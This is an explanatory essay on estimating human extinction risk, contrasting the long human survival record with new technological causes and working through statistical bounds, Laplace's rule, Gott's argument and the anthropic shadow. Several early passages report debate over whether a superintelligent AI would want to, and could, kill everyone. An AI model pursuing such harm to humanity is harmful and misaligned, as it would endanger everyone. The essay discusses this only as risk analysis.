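# Human extinction risk: the evidence of long survival and the possibility of new technology

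## The two kinds of evidence about human extinction

Human extinction is the death of every human being. The collapse of civilisation, or a disaster that killed most people, would leave survivors who might rebuild. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of the people now alive would leave more than 800,000, as Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025).

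Researchers usually sort the possible causes of human extinction by origin. Natural risk is the chance of extinction from causes that would exist without human technology, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Technological risk comes from causes that human technology creates or greatly strengthens, such as nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews both groups and concludes that extinction would in every case require events that either had a very low probability in the past or have no precedent. Anyone estimating the risk therefore has to use indirect evidence, and people disagree about which evidence to use.

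People who disagree about the risk of human extinction often rely on different evidence. Some point to the survival record, the fact that humans have existed for a known length of time without dying out. They argue that humans must be hard to kill because they have lasted 100,000 years, through ice ages, eruptions and plagues. Others point to a new cause, meaning a possible cause of extinction that was absent for most or all of that record. They answer that none of those years included technology such as a virus designed in a laboratory or a machine more intelligent than people.

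Popular writers have often made the first speaker's argument. An article in The Conversation on whether humans will go extinct notes that the species has survived more than 250,000 years of ice ages, eruptions, pandemics and wars, and infers that it "could easily survive another 250,000 years". An article in Science 2.0 argues that natural disasters cannot wipe out humans because the species is at least 100,000 years old and can live anywhere from the Kalahari to the Arctic with stone-age tools.

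In an interview with the Chronicle of Higher Education, quoted on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that natural hazards are unlikely to end humanity in the next 100 years if people have already survived 100,000. He added that humanity has no record of surviving the dangers that come from powerful new technologies.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

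The survival argument, written out, runs as follows.

1. Humans have existed for at least 100,000 years without dying out.
2. If the chance of extinction in each of those years had been high, humans would very probably have died out by now. So the chance was low.
3. The dangers of the coming century resemble past dangers closely enough that the chance has not risen much.
4. So extinction in the coming century is unlikely.

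The technology argument has the same number of steps.

1. Human technology can create causes of extinction that were absent for most or all of the survival record.
2. Surviving for years in which a cause was absent is little or no evidence that people would survive its presence.
3. At least one of these new causes is likely enough to arise, and likely enough to kill everyone once it does, to matter.
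4. So the chance of extinction is high enough to matter, however long humans have already lasted.

A person can consistently accept the first two premises of both arguments, and Bostrom does. In *Existential Risk*, Bostrom (2013) treats hundreds of thousands of years of human survival as good reason to think that nature will not kill everyone in the next hundred years, and treats new technology as a separate matter. The disagreement is about the third premise of each argument.

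The third premise of the survival argument extends the conclusion from the past to the future. It can fail even for dangers that look old. A small asteroid could strike a nuclear-armed country, whose government might mistake the explosion for an attack and retaliate. A disease that once died out in a single valley can now spread by plane. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) gives both examples and limits its conclusions to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history.

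To defend the premise, it is enough to argue that the traits that saved people from volcanoes would also save them from an engineered virus, even if the two dangers are otherwise unlike. The article in The Conversation lists several such traits. Humans have the widest geographic range of any mammal, eat thousands of species, and can change their behaviour in minutes, while other animals need generations to change their genes. They are so numerous that a war or pandemic that killed 99 per cent of them would leave tens of millions. The defence is attractive because none of these traits depends on where the danger comes from. Its weakness is that a technology, unlike a volcano, can be designed or used in ways that get round them. The same article grants that human cleverness has created new dangers, and says that "so far" people have escaped every trap they set for themselves.

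The technology argument depends just as much on its third premise. Without it, the first two premises establish only that extinction by a new cause is possible and that the survival record does not exclude it. Many things are possible in that sense but deserve no attention. To show that extinction by a new cause is probable enough to matter, someone has to describe how the cause would arise and reach everybody, and give some reason to think that these steps would happen. How probable is enough depends partly on the stakes. Bostrom argues that even a small chance of an existential catastrophe (a term that covers extinction and also the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) could have great practical importance.

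In *Will AI Destroy Us?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published the transcript of a 2023 discussion with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI safety. Yudkowsky argued that engineers are on course to build something smarter than humanity whose preferences nobody knows how to shape, and that people would probably die as a result. Marcus granted the possibility but denied the third premise. He accepted that machines will one day be smarter than people, but not that they would by default want something fatal to humans. He also did not accept that they would succeed, because it is "pretty hard to actually terminate the entire human species": there are people in Antarctica, and some people would respond differently to any given pathogen.

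Yudkowsky responded to the hope that researchers will learn as they go by saying that science is much harder "when your first wrong attempt destroys the human species". This restates the second premise, since a danger with no past failures to study also has no record. The argument gives a reason to worry about being wrong, but it does not by itself show that the first attempt would be fatal. Aaronson and Marcus both made this point when they agreed that humanity would be in deep trouble if there were only one try, but did not accept that there would be only one.

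### How often a threat arises, and whether it kills everyone

"How easy is it to end human life?" combines two questions. The first is about frequency, or how often a given kind of threat arises. The second is about lethality, or the chance that such an event kills everyone if it happens. A common threat can almost never be fatal to the species, while one so rare that nobody has encountered it can be fatal nearly every time.

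The two combine into the extinction rate, the chance of extinction per year, which researchers write as μ. (House fires have a rate in the same sense: if one house in 500 burns down each year, the rate is 1 in 500 per year.) For a single rare cause,

$$\mu_{\text{cause}} \approx f \times \ell$$

where *f* is the chance per year that the event happens and *ℓ* is its lethality.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite two estimates of how often volcanic eruptions throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. The older estimate is once every 1.1 million years on average, and the newer one is once every 17,000 years. If the newer estimate is right, *Homo sapiens* has lived through about a dozen such eruptions in 200,000 years, so a typical one cannot have a high chance of wiping out the species. The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, took place about 74,000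 years ago. Some researchers have argued that it left few human survivors, but archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it.

The record of human survival is much weaker evidence about large asteroids. Objects at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once in 6 million years, so the expected number of such impacts in 200,000 years is around 0.03. Humans have very probably never lived through one, so their survival to date is almost no evidence that they would. Specialists disagree about whether they would. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the philosopher Toby Ord thinks the impact of a 10-kilometre asteroid could threaten extinction, while other scholars expect some populations to survive.

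The opening exchange therefore conflates two claims. Humans' survival for 100,000 years supports the claim that the extinction rate was low, but it doesn't show that humans are hard to kill, which is a claim about lethality. The rate would also have been low if humans were fragile but lucky enough to live on a quiet planet. The Science 2.0 article rightly notes that the past 100,000 years included no massive impact, and it turns to different evidence. It argues that because turtles, crocodiles and small mammals survived the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs, humans with basic tools should survive too. Neither that argument nor Marcus's remark about Antarctica relies on the record of human survival.

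Arguments from lethality may be the more common kind about AI. A participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, wrote that the difficulty of killing nearly everyone was perhaps the most common argument there against extinction by AI, according to the explanatory page *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* Vermeer's team at RAND asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They began with the hypothesis that humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for an AI to wipe out, and concluded that doing so would be very hard but not impossible.

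For a new cause, a small lethality does not guarantee a small risk. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war somewhere between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone. Taking the lower end of Kennedy's range, the chance of extinction that year was

$$\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{1000} = \frac{1}{3000}$$

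which is more than four times their most cautious ceiling on the yearly natural risk, about 1 in 14,000. Neither input is a measurement. The first is one man's guess in the middle of a crisis, and the second is an assumption for the sake of the sum. But the sum does show that someone who thinks nuclear war would almost certainly leave survivors can still rank it above every asteroid and volcano put together.

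### How long humans have survived

The figure of 100,000 years is a lower bound on the age of the species. Bostrom writes "over" 100,000 years, and the Science 2.0 article uses "at least". People use the figure because it is round and safely below the fossil dates.

Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia date to 195,000 years ago, give or take 5,000. A more recent find from Morocco dates to 315,000 years ago, give or take 34,000, but its braincase has a more primitive shape, and whether to count it as anatomically modern may be a matter of judgment. The genus *Homo*, which includes modern humans and their closest extinct relatives, goes back about 2 million years. The round figure of 100,000 years is about half of the Ethiopian date, a third of the Moroccan one and a twentieth of the age of the genus.

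A longer record is stronger evidence for the survival argument, but each earlier starting point requires an extra assumption. Starting with the genus assumes that modern humans share an extinction rate with ancestors who had smaller brains and simpler tools. It also counts the lineage's 2 million years as survival, although *Homo erectus*, the Neanderthals and the Denisovans all disappeared in that time and only one species is left. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues base their most cautious figures on 200,000 years, which seems the sensible choice for most purposes. None of these starting points helps to estimate the risk from a technology that is ten years old or has not been built yet.

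### Likelihood, prior and base rate

A few terms from statistics help explain how much evidence a long record provides. The likelihood of a hypothesis is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. If it rained overnight, the street would almost certainly be wet in the morning, so a wet street gives the rain hypothesis a high likelihood. This differs from the probability that it rained, because a cleaning lorry would also have left the street wet.

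To get from one to the other, a person needs a prior, which is the probability they gave the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Suppose it rains on one night in five, and the lorry wets the street on one dry night in ten. The prior for rain is then 20 per cent. Out of every 100 mornings, the street is wet from rain on 20 and from the lorry on 8, so the posterior after seeing a wet street is 20 out of 28, or about 71 per cent.

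The survival record works in the same way. If the extinction rate had been a constant 1 in 10,000 per year, a species would survive 100,000 years about once in 22,000 tries. If it had been 1 in a million, the species would survive about nine times in ten. The record therefore counts heavily against the first hypothesis, and two people with different priors will both move towards the second. But both hypotheses are about past years. Someone who believes that a new cause of extinction arrived last year, or will arrive in twenty years, can accept this calculation and keep the same opinion about the future.

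The survival argument can also be stated as a base rate, which is how often something has happened among past cases judged similar. A motor insurer who knows that 3 in 100 drivers claim each year starts from 3 per cent for a new customer. The set of past cases is called the reference class, and the insurer would get a different figure by looking only at drivers under 25. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the base rate for human extinction is zero, so any estimate of the threat from technology should start from zero. The essay treats this as only mild comfort, since the past is a limited guide.

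The advice to start from a prior of zero cannot be right if taken literally, because no evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero. A person who held one could watch an engineered plague spread across every continent and still put the risk of extinction at zero. "Start very low" is a more reasonable reading. How low depends on the reference class, since over 99 per cent of all species that have ever existed are now extinct.

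## What the survival record shows about natural risks

*Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct, so nobody can measure its natural extinction rate by counting past extinctions. Adding up the known dangers also has problems, because the estimate for each is uncertain and the list may leave out dangers that nobody has discovered. Scientists only learned in the 1960s that a large asteroid may once have hit the Earth, according to *Summary of The Precipice*, an outline of Toby Ord's book on existential risk.

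Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid both problems by working from the survival record. Humans survived every natural danger of the past 200,000 years, including any that scientists have yet to identify. The method cannot measure each danger separately, but it does set an upper limit on their combined risk.

### A ceiling on the extinction rate

The model starts from the assumption that the extinction rate μ stayed constant. Studies of how long species and larger groups last in the fossil record suggest that this is a good approximation. With a constant rate, the chance that a species lasts at least *t* years is

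$$P(T \ge t) = e^{-\mu t}$$

where *T* is the total lifespan of the species and *e* is about 2.718. The formula comes from repeated multiplication. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − μ, and multiplying that by itself *t* times gives very nearly $e^{-\mu t}$. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 per year, for example, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is $e^{-2}$, or about 14 per cent.

Humans' survival time is known but their extinction rate is not, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat the same expression as the likelihood of each possible rate, given that humans have lasted *t* years. This likelihood is close to 1 for very low rates and falls towards zero as the rate rises. Survival therefore puts an upper bound on the rate but no lower bound.

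To fix the ceiling, they compare each rate with a very low one, 1 in 100 million per year, at which humans would almost certainly have survived. They then look for the rate whose likelihood is only a small fraction *L* of that. The answer is, very nearly,

$$\mu = \frac{\ln(1/L)}{t}$$

When *L* is one in ten, the numerator of this fraction is 2.30, so a record of 200,000 years gives a ceiling of 1 in 87,000 per year. When *L* is one in a million, the numerator is 13.8, and the same record gives a ceiling of 1 in 14,000 per year.

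A record of 100,000 years is half as long, so the ceilings are twice as high. At a relative likelihood of one in ten,

$$\mu = \frac{2.30}{100{,}000} = 2.3 \times 10^{-5}$$

which is 1 in 43,000 per year, or 0.23 per cent per century. At one in a million the rate is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is 1 in 7,200 per year, or 1.4 per cent per century.

The table applies the formula to several possible starting points. All but the first come from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues.

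| Length of record | Starting point | Yearly ceiling, likelihood one in ten | Per century | Yearly ceiling, likelihood one in a million | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years | Round lower limit | 1 in 43,000 | 0.23% | 1 in 7,200 | 1.4% |
| 200,000 years | Ethiopian fossils | 1 in 87,000 | 0.12% | 1 in 14,000 | 0.69% |
| 315,000 years | Moroccan fossil | 1 in 137,000 | 0.07% | 1 in 23,000 | 0.44% |
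| 588,000 years | Split from the Neanderthals | 1 in 255,000 | 0.04% | 1 in 43,000 | 0.23% |
| 2 million years | Origin of the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 140,000 | 0.07% |

Ord (2015) used rounder numbers in *Will we cause our own extinction?*, a talk given before the paper appeared. He put the total natural risk below 1 per cent per century, and probably below 0.1 per cent.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that nature has changed little in the past 10,000 years and has not killed humanity in those 100 centuries, so it is unlikely to do so in the next one. The conclusion is reasonable, but 100 centuries of survival is weak evidence for it. Even if the risk were 2.3 per cent per century, humanity would have had a one in ten chance of surviving that long. The longer survival record reduces that risk figure by a factor of ten or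 more.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that even if the rate was not constant, the same ceiling applies to its average over the whole period. But the recent rate could be far above that average. A species that faces a risk of 1 in 87,000 per year for 200,000 years has a one in ten chance of surviving. It would have the same chance if it faced no risk for 199,000 years and then 1 in 430 per year for the last thousand. Survival alone is not evidence for one history over the other. Anyone who uses the ceiling to forecast the next century therefore needs a separate reason to think that the recent rate is close to the average. We have a good one for asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, since nothing people have done in the past thousand years has made either more frequent.

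### What a prior adds

The probability that the extinction rate is below a given value depends on the prior as well as the likelihood. A relative likelihood of one in ten for that value therefore does not mean there is a 90 per cent probability that the rate is lower.

Suppose two people think the natural extinction rate over the past 100,000 years was either 1 in 43,000 per year or close to zero. The first starts by giving each rate a 50 per cent probability and, after taking human survival into account, lowers the probability of the higher rate to about 9 per cent. The second starts 90 per cent sure of the higher rate and ends at 47 per cent. Both now consider the higher rate much less likely than they did, but they still disagree.

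The stricter ceiling depends much less on the prior. Someone who began 99 per cent sure of a rate of 1 in 7,200 per year, with the other 1 per cent on a rate close to zero, would give the higher rate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 after taking the survival record into account. This is why Snyder-Beattie and colleagues can call their ceiling of 1 in 14,000 nearly certain without choosing a prior. Only someone who had almost ruled out low rates in advance could still doubt it.

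With more than two possible rates, the prior has to spread probability over a range, and there is more than one natural way to do this. If all rates are equally probable beforehand, the chance that the true rate is above 1 in 43,000, given the survival record, is 10 per cent, so the misreading gives the right answer in this case. But this prior is more pessimistic than it seems, because if it runs from zero to 1 in 1,000 per year, nine-tenths of it lies above 1 in 10,000. A different prior gives equal weight to each tenfold step, so that a rate between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 is as probable as one between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. If the steps run from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100, the chance that the rate exceeds 1 in 43,000 falls to about half a per cent.

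### Laplace's rule of succession

The best-known way to turn a run of successes into a forecast is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1814. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, explains it with Laplace's own example. An urn contains black and white balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and the first *n* balls are all white. If every proportion was equally probable at the start, the chance that the next ball is black is

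$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

If each draw represents a century and a black ball represents extinction, the chance of extinction in the next century is 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1 per cent, after 1,000 safe centuries. After 2,000, it is about 0.05 per cent. *Summary of The Precipice* also gives 0.05 per cent, as the upper end of a best guess, and a more confident ceiling of 0.34 per cent per century. At that higher rate, humans would have had about 1 chance in 900 of lasting 200,000 years.

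Ord works out the continuous-time version, assuming that every extinction rate up to some maximum is equally probable beforehand. The estimated rate after *t* years then approaches 1/*t*. After 100,000 years, that is 1 in 100,000 per year, or again 0.1 per cent per century.

The estimated risk falls as the record lengthens, even though the model assumes that the real rate never changes. Ord compares this to a radioactive substance with an unknown half-life. Each hour that an atom does not decay suggests that the half-life is long, but the atom itself has not changed. Similarly, a long history of survival is evidence that the natural danger was small, not that surviving has made the species more resilient.

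There are good reasons to treat 0.1 per cent as a high estimate. When *n* is zero, Laplace's rule gives one half, so applying it to extinction means giving a brand-new species an even chance of dying out in its first century. No biologist would expect that. The philosopher of science Norton objects more generally to using a spread-out prior to represent ignorance. Such a prior gives each possibility a very low probability, which doesn't distinguish a possibility we know nothing about from one that the evidence counts strongly against.

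The rule can also be too optimistic. Ord points out that if the true rate cannot be below some minimum, a long enough record stops lowering the estimate. There must be such a minimum for humans, since very large asteroids sometimes hit the Earth. But the frequencies of known disasters suggest that it is low, so for a record of 100,000 years the first problem matters more.

### Gott's argument from past duration

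The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993) reached almost the same numbers without any model of extinction. He took the Copernican principle, the idea that an observer should not expect to be in a special place, and applied it to time. If someone observes a thing at a moment that is not special, that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the thing's lifetime, so there is a 95 per cent chance that it falls in the middle 95 per cent.

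At the start of that middle stretch, one-fortieth of the lifetime has passed, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end, the proportions are reversed. A thing that has lasted *t* years should therefore last between *t*/39 and 39*t* more years, with 95 per cent confidence. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) applies this to *Homo sapiens*, taking its age as 200,000 years, and gets a range of 5,100 to 7.8 million more years. An age of 100,000 years would give about 2,600 to 3.9 million more years.

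The method has worked well in some everyday cases. Gott applied it to 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his 1993 paper came out. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the predicted limits. He also applied it to the 313 heads of state and government then in power and reported a success rate of just under 95 per cent.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that such results do not justify the forecasts. In any large collection of things in progress, about 95 per cent must be in the middle 95 per cent of their lives, but this describes the whole collection without regard to the age of each thing. Once the age of a particular thing is known, a forecast should depend on how long things of that kind usually last.

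Gott applied his formula to himself in 1993, when he was 46, and it gave him between 1.2 and 1,806 more years. He calculated that it would be right for about 96 per cent of the people then alive, but a mortality table would be far more useful to a life insurer. Ord describes the same problem as the difference between calibration and accuracy. The guess that something will last as long again as it already has is too high half the time and too low half the time, but it can still be far off in either direction.

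Caves concludes that Gott's formula is safe only for things with no identifiable time scale. Humans have one if we compare them with other mammals, as Gott himself did. Mammal species last 2 million years on average, which would give a typical one between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years. Gott found the similarity to his own result sobering. The upper limits nearly agree, but the lower limits differ by a factor of ten. The near-term forecasts differ by the same factor. Gott's formula gives a 200,000-year-old species a 0.05 per cent chance of dying out in the next century, while the mammal average gives 0.005 per cent.

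Laplace's rule also gives the first of those figures for 2,000 safe centuries. In *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future*, Pisaturo (2009) calls Gott's arguments flawed and contradictory but finds one of his conclusions plausible, and shows that it is mathematically equivalent to Laplace's rule. The agreement between the two methods is therefore not independent support for either. Pisaturo does not reject all reasoning from past duration, and proposes another way to measure how much evidence past duration gives. In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, Kierland and Monton (2005) similarly find problems in the details of Gott's argument but defend the idea that, in many circumstances, the older a process is, the longer it is likely to continue.

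That modest idea is enough for natural extinction, without the Copernican principle, because the exponential model already explains why a long survival record favours a low extinction rate.

### Checks against other species and known disasters

The upper limit on natural extinction risk rests on one species, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues made four comparisons with other evidence. Most of this evidence also has the advantage that it would look the same whether or not humans had survived to collect it.

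One fossil study of mammals estimated 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for a single species. Another found 0.4. Estimates from family trees built from genetic data are 0.023 for mammals and between 0.2 and 0.4 for primates, though other researchers have criticised that method. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*, a study of species now close to extinction, uses a background rate of 2 extinctions per 10,000 species per century, or 0.02 per cent per century for each species. This is nearly the same as the highest of the mammal estimates.

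All of these rates are well below the ceilings for 200,000 years. The highest is about one-sixth of the 1 in 87,000 ceiling and less than one-thirtieth of the 1 in 14,000 ceiling. Because the gap is so large, this comparison is a weak test of the ceilings. The mammal figures are more useful as an estimate of the rate itself. They suggest that the natural risk to a typical mammal species is at most about a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives for 1,000 safe centuries.

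Humans are not typical mammals. Their wide range, varied diet and large numbers favour their survival, but they also have large bodies and long generations, which researchers have sometimes linked to higher risk.

Other hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, are a closer comparison. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median for hominin species is about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for missing fossils. If the extinction rate is constant, those medians imply an annual extinction risk between 1 in 1.4 million and 1 in 900,000. Even these figures may overstate the natural risk to people now, because our own ancestors probably helped drive some of the other species extinct.

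The third comparison was with the frequency of natural disasters. If a disaster that always caused human extinction happened more often than the ceiling allows, the ceiling would be wrong. Asteroids at least 1 kilometre across strike about once in 500,000 years. Flood basalts, enormous outpourings of lava that geologists have linked to mass extinctions, occur about once in 32 million years. Nearby stars explode about once in 100 million years, and dangerous gamma-ray bursts occur about once in 170 million years.

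The newer of the two estimates for large volcanic eruptions, one every 17,000 years, is slightly below the ceiling of 1 in 14,000 per year, although Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe it as above that ceiling. It is well above the ceiling of 1 in 87,000, but this is not a contradiction, because the ceilings apply to extinctions and most eruptions of this size evidently do not cause one. The events more likely to threaten the whole species, such as flood basalts and asteroids more than 5 kilometres across, are rarer than even the lowest ceiling of 1 in 870,000.

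The last comparison was with mass extinctions. There have been five major ones in the past 541 million years, or 18 counting smaller ones, which is at most one every 30 million years on average. A species that could die out only in a mass extinction would face a risk of about 0.0003 per cent per century. Mammal species die out far more often, so most of their extinctions must have had more ordinary causes, such as a changing habitat or a better competitor. Such causes seem unlikely to wipe out a species that lives on every continent.

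### Natural risks that may have changed

This reasoning assumes that natural dangers are roughly the same now as they were in the past. Over the very long run, they have changed. *Estimating survival probability using the terrestrial extinction history* (2020), which uses the fossil record to estimate how often life survives on a planet, notes that the extinction rate among groups of sea animals has declined over the past 540 million years. This does not weaken the argument, because an upper limit on natural risk still holds if the risk is falling, and the 200,000 years of human survival are less than a two-thousandth of that period.

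A recent rise in natural risk would be more serious, and it is easiest to imagine for disease. In *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, Manheim (2018) argues that the chance of a very large natural pandemic is more uncertain than the historical record or earlier analyses suggest. Those analyses relied on an informal argument that such pandemics must be rare because history contains almost none. Manheim objects that this argument does not account for biases in which events appear in the historical data, or for reasons the risk may have changed over time. Air travel is one example of such a reason.

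Sources disagree on whether epidemics have become more common. The World Health Organization's 2023 handbook on epidemics states that they are happening more often and spreading faster and further than ever. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, an article on how health agencies describe these risks, calls that claim poorly founded. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that modern technology, humanity's wider geographic range and its larger population may have reduced several natural risks. They leave these improvements out because they want an upper bound on the risk.

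"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" answers the worry about disease with a calculation. Suppose someone claims that a natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of wiping out humanity. The paper's most cautious ceiling on the purely natural risk is about 1 in 14,000 per year, and its most optimistic is 1 in 870,000. For the claim to be true, modern conditions must have made the danger at least 14 times greater under the first ceiling, or at least 870 times greater under the second. More generally, if a risk is more than twice the ceiling, most of it must come from changes people have made.

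The reply does not rule out that modern conditions have multiplied the danger, and a factor of 14 is not absurd for a disease that can now reach every continent in days. But anyone who makes that claim has to defend a factor that large. Their argument would mostly be about aircraft, cities and farming, so the danger would be natural only in its origin.

Published estimates of the natural risk are much lower than 1 in 1,000 per year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes. The median participant put the chance that a natural pandemic would wipe out humanity before 2100 at 0.05 per cent, or about 1 in 180,000 per year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that such answers are subjective and unreliable. Ord's estimate, reported in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, is 0.01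 per cent over the next 100 years, and it also covers disasters that would permanently damage humanity's potential without killing everyone.

The survey figure is about half the ceiling of 1 in 87,000, and Ord's is less than a tenth of it. Both figures are therefore consistent with modern travel having made no difference.

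## Whether survivors can learn from having survived

The upper limits on natural risk depend on human survival being evidence of a low extinction rate. Critics object that anyone alive to look would find a record of survival, however dangerous the past had been. *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this objection to prophets of doom. People can notice that a prophet was wrong only if they are still alive, so a long list of failed predictions may be little evidence of how reliable the prophets are.

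This is an example of an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises when some outcomes would have left nobody to observe them. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) imagine that some cosmic process sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years. Almost every planet would then be lifeless, but any observers would live on one that had escaped sterilisation for billions of years. They argue that the survival of life on Earth therefore does not rule this out. If it were true, Earth would probably be sterilised soon.

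### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, turned the objection into a simple model. In a given period, a catastrophe happens with probability *P*. If it happens, humans survive it with probability *Q*, which is one minus its lethality. There are three possible histories: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that humans survive, and a catastrophe that kills them. Survivors know that they are not in the third. For them, the probability that a catastrophe happened is

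$$\frac{PQ}{1 - P + PQ}$$

In their example, a volcanic eruption like the one at Toba has an even chance of happening in each million years, and humans have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it, so *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1. Out of 200 planets with these odds, 100 would have no eruption over a million years. The other 100 would have one, and 10 of those populations would survive. That leaves 110 planets with survivors, and only 10 of them, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past, although the true chance of an eruption was 1 in 2.

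The true chance is 5.5 times the survivors' figure. Ćirković and colleagues call this ratio the overconfidence parameter and conclude that the actual probability of the event is 5.5 times "our initial estimate". In general the ratio is

$$\frac{1 - P + PQ}{Q}$$

which grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. If a catastrophe always kills everyone, survivors will find none in their past, whether such events are common or rare. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for such events people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

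"Anthropic Shadow: Observation Selection Effects and Human Extinction Risks" uses the term anthropic shadow for past catastrophes that no one could discover, because they would have prevented observers from existing. One example is the impact of an asteroid 100 kilometres across. If one had hit Earth in the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater, so the paper argues that the absence of such a crater does not show that these impacts are rare.

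The worry applies to hazards that could have destroyed humans or their ancestors and whose frequency is uncertain and estimated mainly from evidence on the Earth. Asteroids, very large eruptions, exploding stars and extreme solar flares all meet these conditions to some degree. A collision with a black hole largely does not, because astronomers can estimate its probability from their knowledge of stars near the Sun. Telescope searches for asteroids also provide evidence besides craters.

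### Evidence from the ages of planets

Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that would be available even if the Earth had survived only by luck, including some from other planets and stars. If a physical process had turned another planet in the solar system into a black hole, astronomers could still detect its mass. The many stars more than 10 billion years old are evidence that nothing destroys stars very often.

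These tests do not work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Light from the destruction would arrive at the same moment as the destruction itself, so nobody could see a region that had already been destroyed.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the date the Earth formed to put an upper limit on even this danger. Suppose vacuum decay destroys a typical region once every τ years on average. The chance that a region survives until time *t* is then $e^{-t/\tau}$. If τ were short, few regions would last long enough to produce observers later, so nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early.

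Astronomers have estimated how many habitable planets formed at each time since the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied that distribution, $f_p(t_p)$, by the chance that a region would last until the planet formed:

$$f_p^*(t_p) \propto f_p(t_p)\,e^{-t_p/\tau}$$

The result is the distribution of formation dates that observers should find. Nobody knows how long observers usually take to evolve on a planet, but the result does not depend on it. The chance of surviving both periods is the product of the chances of surviving each, so the waiting time multiplies the probability of every formation date by the same factor, which cancels out.

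The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If the average time between sterilising events were less than 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5 per cent of observers would find that their planet had formed so late. The figure falls below 1 per cent if the average is under 1.6 billion years, and below 0.1 per cent if it is under 1.1 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore conclude, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that such events happen no more than about once in a billion years.

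The calculation assumes a constant rate, and they estimate that uncertainty about planet formation could change the results by about 20 per cent. Neither problem threatens the broad conclusion. But the bound covers only events that permanently sterilise a planet, so it does not cover an eruption that killed every human but left other species alive. It also does not cover disasters that depend on human technology, unless nature causes equivalent events, as it does with high-energy particle collisions.

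### How long observers take to appear

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues faced the same objection on a much shorter timescale. A species may need a long time to reach what they call observerhood, the stage at which it has the language, writing and science to measure the length of its own past. Any species that reaches this stage will find that it has survived that long, even if most similar species died out on the way.

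To allow for this, they let *S* be the time a species takes to reach observerhood and *T* its total lifespan. Their original likelihood was the chance of lasting *t* years at an extinction rate μ. The adjusted version is the chance of lasting *t* years given that the species lasts long enough to become observers:

$$\mathcal{L}^*(\mu) = P(T > t \mid T > S, \mu)$$

They tried four models of how observers appear.

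| Model | How a species reaches observerhood | Effect on the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Single step, constant rate | One chance event, such as a mutation that makes language possible | Less than a twofold rise |
| Single step, increasing rate | One chance event that becomes more likely, perhaps as the population grows | Limited, unless the rate increases very steeply |
| Several steps | A series of chance events in tools, culture or language | Limited, unless there are many steps |
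| Fixed time | A gradual process that always takes exactly τ years | Potentially unlimited |

In the constant-rate model, the effect is largest when the step is so improbable that it would usually take far longer than 200,000 years. The adjusted likelihood then becomes

$$\mathcal{L}^*(\mu) = (1 + \mu t)\,e^{-\mu t}$$

The factor in brackets makes high extinction rates more compatible with the evidence, but the exponential still falls much faster than that factor grows. With a record of 200,000 years, the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 per year rises to about 1 in 51,000, and the ceiling of 1 in 14,000 rises to about 1 in 12,000.

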